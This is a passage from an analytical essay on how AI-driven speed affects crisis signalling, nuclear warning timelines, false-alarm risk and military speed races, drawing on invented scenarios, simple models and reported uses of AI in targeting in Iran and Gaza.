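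A quick answer may even frighten the rival. In *The effects of observed decision time on expectations of extremity and cooperation*, Evans and van de Calseyde found across four studies that people expect fast decisions to be extreme, either very selfish or very cooperative. In some of the studies, participants also thought fast deciders were less conflicted and less moral. A government that answers a threat within minutes may therefore strengthen its reputation for resolve but also raise its rival's estimate of the chance of attack, the p in the threshold formula.

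### From seconds to states

These experiments differ greatly from a crisis between armed states. Each buyer was one person with two buttons, 11 seconds and a few dollars at stake, and the only hidden information was a number. A government's answer passes through ministries, allies and translators, and part of the delay may come from time zones or a minister's travel.

The seller also knew when the buyer began deciding. A rival often does not know when a government began deciding, and if it is unaware that the government has discovered something, it will not notice the government's silence. Kennedy's delay in 1962 could not at first look like weakness to Moscow because Moscow did not know he had learned of the missiles in Cuba.

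Konovalov and Krajbich accept that multitasking and poor internet connections add noise to response times outside the laboratory, and they call for field experiments. They also cite data from millions of eBay negotiations, in which sellers' response times reflected the quality of the offer, even when the sellers were experienced. So timing can stay informative in a noisy setting. But an eBay seller who misjudges a pause only loses some money on a sale, while a state in a crisis may face a surprise attack.

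Another difference is that the experiments compare slow refusals with fast ones. A slow acceptance has the opposite meaning, since it comes from someone who was tempted to refuse. A government that has said nothing so far has shown only that it does not find the choice obvious, and it may be close to conceding or to opening fire.

### An hour of silence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a rival should learn from a delay. Suppose the rival starts by thinking that a government is as likely to be resolved as irresolute. In the past, resolved governments answered a challenge within an hour with a chance of 0.3, and irresolute ones with a chance of 0.1. An hour passes without an answer. Resolved governments stay silent that long with a chance of 0.7 and irresolute ones with a chance of 0.9, so the rival's belief that this government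 is resolved becomes

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 44%

The government has lost only six percentage points by staying silent, because most governments of either kind take longer than an hour to respond. Now suppose AI speeds up detecting the challenge and preparing a response. The table gives invented chances for the original case and two stages of change.

| | Resolved state answers within the hour | Irresolute state answers within the hour | Belief in resolve after silence | Belief in resolve after a fast answer |
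|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.3 | 0.1 | 44% | 75% |
| With AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 17% | 64% |
| With AI, once irresolute states hurry too | 0.9 | 0.85 | 40% | 51% |

With AI, the same hour of silence lowers the rival's belief in the state's resolve to 17%. Silence becomes this damaging when AI speeds up resolved states more than irresolute ones. If AI had instead cut the chance of silence to a tenth for both, from 0.7 to 0.07 for resolved states and from 0.9 to 0.09 for irresolute ones, silence would still leave the belief at 44%. An uneven speedup could well happen, because software can shorten the staff work that causes most of the delay in a government that already knows its answer, but it can't settle a disagreement among ministers about whether to fight.

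Irresolute states then have a strong reason to hurry, since a fast answer makes the rival 64% sure of their resolve, while silence leaves it only 17% sure. Once they do hurry, a fast answer raises the rival's belief only from 50% to 51%, so the rival learns almost nothing from it. Silence still lowers that belief to 40%, so no government wants to be the first to slow down. All of them give up some checking and debate by hurrying, and hardly any gain a better reputation.

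Konovalov and Krajbich derive a similar outcome in a simplified version of their bargaining game, where a buyer must spend costly time to learn exactly what the good is worth. If sellers can see how long buyers take, a stable outcome is for all buyers to answer fast. The real players sped up, but not completely, and their timing remained informative. Irresolute governments may also not fully imitate the speed of resolved ones if a fast, firm answer commits them to a fight they do not want. Such an answer is riskier for an irresolute government than for a resolved one, so it remains a credible sign of resolve. A tool that let a government make quick, impressive moves and easily reverse them would remove most of this difference in risk.

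A rival may also misjudge which row of the table applies. Suppose a resolved government has kept its old procedures, so it still has a 70% chance of staying silent for an hour, but its rival believes it has automated its staff work. After an hour of silence, the rival will put the chance that the government is resolved at 17%, when it should put it at 44%.

### Waiting in a long crisis

These figures assume that resolved states answer sooner, but a government that trusts its second-strike capability might take its time. If the first row were reversed, so that resolved states had a 0.1 chance of answering within the hour and irresolute states had a 0.3 chance, silence would raise the belief in resolve to 56%.

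*Dynamic Screening*, a 2025 paper by the political scientist Noam Reich in the *Journal of Politics*, sets out a theory in which waiting can suggest either resolve or weakness. In the crisis it describes, each of two states can start a war, concede or wait at any moment. Each knows its own resolve but is unsure of the other's. Waiting does a little harm by taking up leaders' attention, keeping troops mobilised and unsettling markets. It also ties the state's reputation to the outcome, so conceding becomes more damaging as the crisis goes on.

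A state that expects to do well in a war has little reason to wait, so it attacks early. A state that expects to do badly could bluff for a while, but the other side might attack before it concedes, so it concedes early. The states that keep waiting are moderately resolved.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be eager to fight, moderately resolved or ready to give in. Suppose also that a moderately resolved state has an 80% chance of still waiting after a week, while each of the other types has a 20% chance. If the state is still waiting after a week, the probability the rival gives to moderate resolve rises from 33% to 67%, and the probability it gives to each of the other types falls to 17%.

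Staying in the contest therefore suggests more resolve than conceding would, but less than fighting would. Reich emphasises the comparison with fighting, predicting that rivals will see investment in diplomacy as a sign of irresolution because a state that liked its prospects in a war would have started one already. That may encourage a rival to hold out for a better deal, but it should also make the rival less afraid of an imminent attack, which weakens the motive for pre-emption.

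Reich's model also gives reason to doubt that a single hour's delay matters much. In the older theory of costly signalling, resolved states spend money or stake their reputation to prove they mean what they say, and one dramatic act can abruptly change a rival's mind. In Reich's model, states learn about each other gradually as the crisis continues. A rival that reasoned this way would infer little from one slow reply unless it had expected an immediate answer.

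### Whether a reputation follows

A slow reply does lasting harm only if the rival, or a third state watching, remembers it in the next dispute. The traditional view of deterrence, which Rathbun and colleagues take from the political scientist Robert Jervis, assumes that rivals remember. In this view, an aggressor tests a state over something small, sees it retreat and presses harder over something larger. Minor disputes therefore matter a great deal as evidence of resolve, and minor delays might too.

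Rathbun and colleagues name Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press among the scholars who doubt that credibility matters so much. Mercer argues that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. A rival welcomes a retreat, so it tends to think the retreating state had no choice that time and does not expect it to retreat again. Press argues that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests involved in the present crisis and pay little attention to how the state behaved in earlier ones. If either is right, a slow answer does little harm once the crisis is over. It could still do harm during the crisis, because silence is evidence of what the state intends now, even if the rival ignores its past behaviour.

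Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo compared many possible cues in a conjoint experiment. Participants judged imaginary countries whose features varied at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of each feature. Members of the public relied heavily on military capabilities, the stakes, the signals a country sent and its past actions. Past actions therefore counted for more than Mercer or Press would predict, at least among people who do not run foreign policy.

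The same result suggests that response time would be one cue among several. Suppose a government's strong army and vital interests have already made its rival 90% sure of its resolve. An hour's silence would lower that to about 88% with the chances before AI (the first row of the table) and to 64% with those after AI (the second row), so a strong reputation would protect a slow government much less once AI is in use.

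### What leaders fear

The loop can run even if rivals draw no conclusion from a delay, as long as leaders believe their rivals do. Lesk's ministers decided by morning that they looked timid. Some of Torvia's generals did think so, but the ministers had no way of knowing that. Even if everyone in Torvia had taken the quiet roads as a sign of calm confidence, the ministers could have had the same fear and given the border commander the same authority to fire.

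This fear may have little to do with calculation. In May 2020, Rathbun and colleagues surveyed 1,615 American adults about their thinking styles and foreign policy beliefs. People who trusted their hunches and first impressions were more likely to agree that their country has to show resolve or other states will exploit it, and that when one nation falls to an aggressor, its neighbours will soon follow. Enjoying hard thinking was not associated with either belief.

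The researchers found a related pattern in 300 volumes of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, which contain more than 142 million words. In a statistical model of which words appear near each other, the vocabulary of deterrence was more closely associated with words for intuition than with words for deliberation. Such associations are only indirect evidence of what officials were thinking, but they are consistent with the researchers' experiment, in which people chose air strikes more often when they had to decide quickly. If worry about looking weak is mostly a gut feeling, a leader may still feel it after learning that scholars doubt its basis.

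A government may rush a decision because it overestimates how much delay would harm its reputation. Suppose a hasty answer from Lesk carries a 5% risk of an error that would do 100 units of harm on the scale used earlier, an expected loss of 5. If an hour's silence would actually mean a reputational loss of 2, Lesk should wait. If its leaders believe the loss would be 10, they will hurry. Torvia's analysts would see only that Lesk now responds in minutes. They could not tell that Lesk was hurrying because it had misjudged their opinion of it, so they would have to plan for a faster opponent.

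## Where AI saves time in a decision and where it takes time away

A government that fears looking slow will want faster tools, and AI can speed up almost every step between a warning and a response. The added speed may give its leaders more time to think or leave its rival with less, depending on which step gets faster and how people use the minutes they save. A nuclear alert is the easiest case to measure because the missile's flight time sets a fixed deadline for the defender.

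### A nuclear alert, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would happen in the United States if Russia fired land-based missiles at it.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket motors |
| 4 | Warning crews must say whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
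| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while radars confirm the attack (minutes 10–15) |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check that the order is genuine and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
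| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

Under the formula for decision time, the president has seven minutes to deliberate, because the attack takes effect after 27 minutes, detection and assessment take 10, and sending the order and emptying the silos takes another 10. The president may lack full confirmation for part of that time. If the radars confirm the attack only in the fifteenth minute, two minutes remain after both kinds of sensor have reported. Blair notes that some advisers also fail to get on the line in time, both in exercises and in real alerts.

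Other estimates divide the half hour differently. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect the president to have less than 10 minutes. *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, gives a maximum of 12. Another timeline from the same organisation leaves at best two or three minutes once crews have established that the alarm is real. In every version the president gets only the time left over from the other steps, so small changes in those steps matter a great deal. Saving three minutes in assessment would lengthen Blair's seven minutes by more than 40%.

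Missiles fired from submarines near the American coast might arrive in half the time. The steps before and after deliberation take 20 minutes in Blair's timeline, so a 15-minute flight would leave no time to deliberate unless crews shortened some of those steps. Blair also expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from nearby submarines to escape detection all the way to their targets, in which case processing the usual warning data faster would not add any time to deliberate.

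The pressure to act fast mostly concerns the missiles in silos and the command system. In the same timeline, American submarines begin firing only after 35 minutes, when Russian warheads have already landed, and bombers need at least eight hours.

### Crises without a fixed deadline

Most decisions in a crisis allow more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress requested, distinguishes windows of a few minutes from windows of hours or a few days. A president could have the longer window after a rival used a nuclear weapon in a regional war. The president would feel pressure to respond before the rival struck again, the military position got worse and allies lost confidence, but a response would not become impossible after any particular hour.

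In such a war, saving a day on intelligence analysis could matter a lot, but three minutes saved on a radar report would hardly help. Part of the pressure also comes from how delay looks to a rival. Chambers and colleagues suggest that a rival might use a nuclear weapon because it expected the United States and its allies to respond too slowly or not at all.

A cyber crisis may have a deadline that the defender does not know. Suppose Lesk's engineers find Torvian software in the controls of a power station. They can study it for weeks if it only collects information, but they may have only until tonight if it will cut the power when Torvia's launchers open fire. AI that quickly worked out the software's purpose would help the ministers mainly by showing them how much time they had.

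### What militaries use AI for

Public accounts of AI in missile warning mostly describe development projects and plans. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), existing American systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically but rely on people to interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for sensor-fusion technology, which would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

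Militaries have adopted AI more slowly in nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that this use of AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense. They mention some continuing work, such as using AI to protect nuclear communications from cyber attack, but think the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures.

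AI can still influence a nuclear decision indirectly. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, points out that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them or could. A language model might summarise reports for an analyst, whose assessment then goes into a briefing for the president. The people at the briefing might not know that AI had shaped it. Evidence about conventional intelligence and targeting is therefore relevant to nuclear crises, although none of it comes from a nuclear alert.

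The US military's main tool for helping commanders choose targets is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from satellites and other sources. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* account, based on unnamed sources, of how the military used Maven before the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. Working with Anthropic's language model Claude, Maven reportedly proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates, ranked them by importance and analysed the results after strikes. One source claimed that the combination had turned weeks of planning into decisions in nearly real time.

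James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

### The pace of strikes in Iran and Gaza

The best-known figure for the Iran war is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) attributes this figure to the *Washington Post*, which gave AI part of the credit.

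In a sworn statement in June, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the pace of strikes at more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Gungor, 2026, *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*). In September, at the conference Harper covered, he said US forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same total for the first month.

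Stanley's two figures average 500 and about 340 targets a day, well below the 1,000 of the first day. The gap makes sense if planners had prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. In that case, the first-day figure shows how many finished plans the military could carry out at once, but is little evidence of how fast it could find and approve a new target.

Stanley made his sworn statement in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power a data centre owned by xAI, which makes the language model Grok. He argued against shutting the turbines down and credited a government version of Grok with greatly increased efficiency. The government ended its contracts with Anthropic just as the war began, but acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). It is therefore unclear how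 much either model contributed to the pace.

The number of strikes per day also doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a target. One thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 100 teams sharing the work evenly could have spent more than two hours on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers have an "exceedingly small" window for checking that targets are legitimate, but he gave no measurement.

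On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. O'Connor cites press reports that the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its own findings, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much a short review contributed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can make the same errors faster.

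*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses investigations by *+972* and *Local Call* into Israeli software that proposes bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous Israeli sources claimed that the number of targets generated rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source described spending about 20 seconds checking each person the software had marked, mainly to make sure the target was male. Another felt that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. These are allegations from a few people, but they describe a shortage of time that the organisation itself created, since no incoming missile required a fast decision.

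A high pace of attack may also fail to bring a quick victory. The joint US-Israeli attack killed Iran's supreme leader within a day, and by July the US commander had reportedly told Washington that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list. Yet O'Connor describes Iran as still attacking US forces in November.

### Where the saved minutes go

AI can change every term in the formula for decision time. If software cuts detection and assessment in Blair's timeline from 10 minutes to 7, the president has 10 minutes to deliberate instead of 7. But if the attacker also finds a way to land its first warheads in 20 minutes instead of 27, the president has only 3 minutes with the software and none without it.

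In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that software which recognises a launch sooner could restore decision time lost to faster missiles. It might also improve how leaders use that time, because a leader with a few extra minutes is more likely to use the slower, more careful reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished from quick, automatic judgement.

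AI can give warning before a launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of signs that an adversary is preparing to act, so that officials can develop options before a missile is in the air. A day's notice of unusual activity at missile bases would be far more useful than a few minutes saved after a satellite had detected a launch.

Faster planning by an attacker may reduce the warning a defender gets. A military that once needed weeks to prepare a list of targets can wait longer before deciding to attack and still be ready. The defender would lose those weeks of warning only if it could have observed some of the planning, for example through intercepted messages. The attacker's ships and aircraft still have to move into range, and software does little to hide or speed up that movement.

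An attacker might also use AI to slow the defender's assessment. Shanahan worries about faked recordings of leaders' statements and tailored disinformation that distorts the signs of an attack. The defender would then have to spend time checking whether the evidence was genuine, even if its sensors were faster than before.

Even when AI saves the defender time, the defender may not use it to think. Suppose Torvia's rocket launchers could open fire at 4 a.m., and Lesk's drones would once have taken until 3 a.m. to get a reliable picture of them. With new software, Lesk has that picture by 2 a.m. Its ministers now have two hours to decide instead of one, and they could use the extra hour to phone Torvia's president. But they could also shell the launchers at 2:10 a.m. Torvia would then lose an hour in which it might have pulled the launchers back or explained what they were for. Torvia cannot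 tell which choice Lesk will make, so it may prepare for the worse one.

In Gaza, if the sources are right, the time saved went into approving more targets. That may be a poor guide to nuclear warning. Commanders in a bombing campaign want more targets, but nobody wants more nuclear alerts, so a warning centre has less reason to reward its crews for approving them quickly. Gaza is a better guide to how a commander might act when waiting risks losing forces. Such a commander may well use the time saved to fire first, and the temptation grows with the advantage of striking first.

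### A false alarm against the clock

How much a few minutes are worth depends partly on how long officers take to recognise a false alarm. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose they need 4 minutes on average, and that an alarm they have not yet cleared is always equally likely to clear in the next minute, however long they have already spent on it. Clearing times then follow an exponential distribution, and the share of false alarms still uncleared after t minutes is

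share uncleared = e^(−t/4)

After 10 minutes, 8% of false alarms remain. If faster detection gives the officers 13 minutes, the share falls to 4%. If a faster attack leaves them 5 minutes, it rises to 29%. In this example, losing five minutes raises the share by 21 percentage points, while gaining three lowers it by only 4.

Even when an alarm has not been shown to be false, the president can still wait instead of launching. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think a president would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. The danger of a mistaken launch grows in a long crisis, when there may be several alarms and leaders already expect the worst.

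Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated this danger from data on false alarms at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack. Assuming that the superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack had about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. They recommended dismantling weapons with short flight times.

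In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a more detailed model of how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure, and treats alarms as a Poisson process, in which they occur at random around a steady average rate. Like Wallace and colleagues, they count an unresolved alert conference during a crisis as a sign of attack. They also consider keeping missile submarines further from the other side's coast, which would give leaders more time and reduce the risk.

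A modest risk from each false alarm adds up over a crisis. If false alarms follow a Poisson distribution with an average of n per crisis, and a share s of them remain uncleared when time runs out, the chance of at least one uncleared alarm is 1 − e^(−ns). The table uses the invented clearing times and an average of eight alarms, chosen to give a result near Wallace and colleagues' 50% when officers have 10 minutes.

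| Minutes available | Chance that one false alarm remains uncleared | Chance of at least one uncleared alarm in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29% | 90% |
| 10 | 8% | 48% |
| 13 | 4% | 27% |

The extra three minutes would therefore be valuable, but only if the number of alarms stayed the same. If more sensitive software doubled the number of alarms to 16, the chance at 13 minutes would be 46%, and almost all of the gain would disappear.

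The exponential assumption also overstates how much the extra minutes help. Real alarms probably differ in difficulty, and the easy ones clear first. Suppose nine alarms in ten take 2 minutes on average and the tenth takes 22, which keeps the overall average at 4. After 10 minutes, 7% remain uncleared, and after 13 minutes, nearly 6% do. The three extra minutes resolve few alarms because almost all of those remaining are difficult.

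The longer an alarm survives checking, the more real it looks. Suppose leaders in a crisis start with a 5% belief that an alarm means an attack, and that an alarm caused by a real attack never clears. By Bayes' rule, with the original exponential clearing times for false alarms, their belief should be 39% if the alarm is still there after 10 minutes and 58% after 13. In peacetime, starting from a belief of one in a thousand, they should be only about 1% sure after 10 minutes. A false alarm that is slow to clear is therefore much more dangerous in a crisis than in peacetime, even with the same software and the same amount of time.

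The numbers used in such models are uncertain. Barrett and colleagues note that there is little public data on how often warning centres have held alert conferences. Wallace and colleagues' estimate is for 1980s weapons and warning systems and applies only once a long crisis has begun.

### How officers used the minutes in 1979 and 1983

In the 1981 article *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, Phillips counted five false alarms in two years around 1980. The most alarming came on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed data from a simulated attack into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected any missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes.

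Software could probably do that comparison in seconds. Agahi describes how AI could check sensor readings for unusual patterns that suggest faulty equipment, and compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. An alarm like the one in 1979 should be among the easiest to identify as false, if the checking software has access to the raw readings and does not depend on the faulty computer.

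The second case came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system Oko signalled incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, but he had no proof at the time. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more.

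Petrov used his minutes to judge what an enemy would do. Faster processing of the satellite's readings might have given him more time to do this, or a better program might have detected the error and raised no alarm. But a program that made the same error and reported it with greater confidence would have made his task harder. As Agahi points out, software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether it is a threat.

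### Why the gain may disappear

Warning software can learn to recognise a rocket launch from real data, because missile tests and space launches supply many examples of what one looks like from orbit. But no one has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. Horowitz concludes that developers would have to use simulations to train software to recognise one, which raises the risk of an undetected flaw. In the false alarm of 1979, the data came from a simulated attack, so a program trained on simulated attacks might have classified it as genuine with great confidence.

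Amoroso and colleagues point out that a system can do very well in tests and still give an officer no assurance that a particular alarm is correct. It may also make errors that a person would easily avoid, and the officer often cannot find out why it reached its conclusion. Because a mistake could start a nuclear war, people should verify the system's output, which may take at least as much time as the software saved. If a program cuts three minutes from assessment but its output takes four minutes to check, the president has one minute less to decide.

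Officers could keep the three minutes by trusting the program, but they would then risk automation bias. Horowitz cites a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better. Those with it missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also cites the American Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 after their crews trusted a mistaken identification. A future officer in Petrov's position might be less willing to doubt a more impressive machine.

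Fear of blame could add to this. Amoroso and colleagues observe that an operator who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame personally, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. The effect depends on how each organisation treats its staff, so a military could weaken it by protecting officers who question a warning in good faith.

Sensor fusion could also undermine the practice of checking satellites against radars. Suppose each kind of sensor gives a false report in 1 alert out of 100, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong in 1 alert out of 10,000. If the same program interprets both sets of data and misreads both in another 1 alert out of 1,000, they will falsely agree about eleven times as often. The president would still hear that two independent systems had confirmed the attack. To prevent this, a military could let the software combine the data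 while separate crews kept checking each source, though this would use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

Officers can also trust AI too little. Horowitz expects a period of distrust to follow early overconfidence, and during that period officers might ignore a program that had correctly identified a false alarm. But he adds that a little distrust of a good program could be useful in missile warning, because it would keep people looking for errors.

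An essay from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how a war could begin when one side raises the readiness of its nuclear forces while it investigates a false alarm. The other side detects this and raises its own, which seems to confirm the warning. In 1979, American fighters took off before officers had dismissed a false alarm. Faster assessment would help if it let officers dismiss such an alarm before any aircraft moved. But if both sides used faster sensors mainly to detect and answer each other's precautions, they could exchange several such moves in the minutes an officer needs to find one faulty reading.

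## How speed turns from an advantage into a requirement

Suppose Lesk's guns need 60 minutes to prepare a barrage, and Torvia needs 40 minutes to move its rocket launchers out of range. Torvia can see the preparations begin, so it has 20 minutes to find out what they mean before it must act. Then Lesk buys software that cuts its preparations to 30 minutes. Torvia's launchers, crews and procedures haven't changed, but even if it starts moving the launchers as soon as the preparations begin, they will get out of range 10 minutes too late. Torvia must now move them faster, move them on weaker evidence or accept that it may lose them.

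Lesk's software makes Torvia less secure at its old pace, whatever Lesk's reasons for buying it, so Torvia is under pressure to speed up too. Suppose each side's security is scored from 0 to 4. While both are slow, each has 3. If only one speeds up, it has 4 and the slow side has 0. If both speed up, each has 2, because neither has an edge and both have less time to think. Speeding up therefore gains a side one point if its rival is slow and two if its rival is fast, because staying slow against a fast rival would leave it with 0.

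So both sides speed up and end with 2 instead of 3, and neither can slow down alone without falling to 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If being the only fast side were worth 2.5 instead of 4, each side would prefer to stay slow as long as its rival did, and the race would start only if one suspected the other of speeding up.

### Competition in speed

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. The definition he uses requires military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year. He cites an estimate that the US defence department spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. That figure is now old, but his argument about speed does not depend on it.

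Scharre describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure. If one military automates to react faster, others may automate "just to keep up". He expects people and machines working together to make better decisions than machines alone, so a military could accept somewhat worse decisions to gain speed and still feel it had no choice. He quotes Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if a competitor's machines made decisions faster, even if those decisions were bad.

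Besides bad decisions in single engagements, Scharre fears that a country's forces could act faster than its political leaders can decide, which would make it hard for the leaders to limit or end a war. For now, militaries let machines handle whole engagements mainly in narrow cases where people are too slow to help, such as defending a ship or base against incoming missiles.

Haste can also do harm years before a crisis if a military fields a system without testing it properly. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous pattern of airflow, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the shortcut happened without pressure from a foreign rival. A rival who seemed about to field a faster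 system would add to the pressure to cut testing.

### A race in rounds

A small model with invented numbers shows how far such a competition could go. Each side starts with a response time of 60 minutes. In every round, each tries to get its own time down to 80% of the rival's last one, but it cannot or will not go below some floor:

next response time = the larger of (0.8 × rival's last response time) and (own floor)

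The table compares a race in which both floors are 5 minutes with one in which Torvia's floor is 15.

| Round | Both sides, floors of 5 | Torvia, floor of 15 | Lesk, floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| 12 | 5 | 15 | 12 |

With equal floors, both sides reach 5 minutes after 12 rounds. They are equally fast in every round, so neither gets the lead it wanted, and each has given up 55 minutes of decision time.

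In the second race, Torvia might hold to 15 minutes because its law requires two ministers to approve any strike. Lesk then settles at 12 minutes, which is 80% of 15. Torvia's rule therefore also lets Lesk keep seven minutes that it would have given up against a less careful rival.

This leaves Torvia always three minutes slower. Torvia could lose its launchers if Lesk's first salvo can destroy them in that time, and Lesk may also read the slowness as weakness. If most of the launchers would survive, the three minutes matter little. Torvia also depends on Lesk being satisfied with a 20% lead. If Lesk wanted to be as fast as possible, it would go down to 5 minutes, and Torvia would be 10 minutes behind.

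The model assumes that each side measures the other's response time correctly, answers every cut with one of its own and pays nothing for extra speed. Some of these assumptions make the race look worse than it would be, because new equipment costs money and governments often take years to notice and respond to a change.

A race can happen even if only one government wants to be faster, or if neither does. If Lesk wants to be 20% faster than Torvia and Torvia wants only to match Lesk, both still reach 5 minutes, though it takes 24 rounds. The same thing happens if both want only to match each other but each believes the other is 10% faster than it is. That mistake is easy to make because militaries hide how fast they can act.

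The race ends early if one side can tolerate a gap. Suppose Torvia is content to be up to 25% slower than Lesk. Lesk cuts its decision time to 48 minutes, Torvia stays at 60, and both stop there. A government is more likely to accept such a gap if its forces would survive being hit first.

### Machines that answer each other

In many military tasks, the time a person needs to decide limits how fast a side can respond. Without that person, the limit might be one second, and the race to cut response time from 60 minutes would last 37 rounds instead of 12.

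Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe political crisis in which two rivals have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. If one swarm attacks, the other has a split second to dodge or hit back before it is destroyed, so its software must treat the first sign of an attack as real. But that sign could be sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction. If the swarm counter-attacks, the other swarm then faces a real attack. The two militaries could not test in advance how their swarms would interact, because neither would share its software with the other.

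During the Cold War, people had minutes or hours to check a false warning of nuclear attack. With the clearing times used earlier, officers would clear 92% of false alarms within 10 minutes but only 0.4% within one second.

Altmann and Sauer point out that programs already trigger unintended reactions in each other in ordinary commerce. In 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other for weeks and pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. One seller eventually noticed and stepped in before anyone bought the book. The price rose slowly enough for a person to intervene, but two swarms would react to each other too quickly for that.

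A runaway exchange is expected only when both sides have swarms. But swarms may also make a surprise attack more tempting, even without a false alarm. They can be cheap, they put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and they are hard to stop because they come from many directions at once. A state without swarms would avoid the runaway exchange but would still be an inviting target, which gives it a reason to acquire them.

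This account assumes that AI works well enough for a military to trust it in battle. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) doubts that it often will. He argues that AI makes predictions from data, but people still have to decide what to predict and what to do with the predictions. A company can collect millions of similar cases and agree on what counts as success, but a military has few wars to learn from, an enemy who changes methods, and officers and politicians who disagree about the goal.

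Lindsay finds an early version of this problem in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence project of the 1980s. Its planners wanted automation because people could not decide fast enough to intercept missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. The programmers could not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, test the system in realistic conditions, or repair it during a war that might last 30 to 90 minutes. Machine learning has replaced the methods Parnas criticised, but it has not removed any of these difficulties.

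Two of Lindsay's other points concern speed. Commanders often require their staff to explain and justify a recommendation, and a faster program does not shorten that step. Machine learning also works best when the patterns it has learned change slowly, so if AI made war move faster, it would undermine one of the conditions it needs to work. In the model, a side's floor might rise as the race went on.

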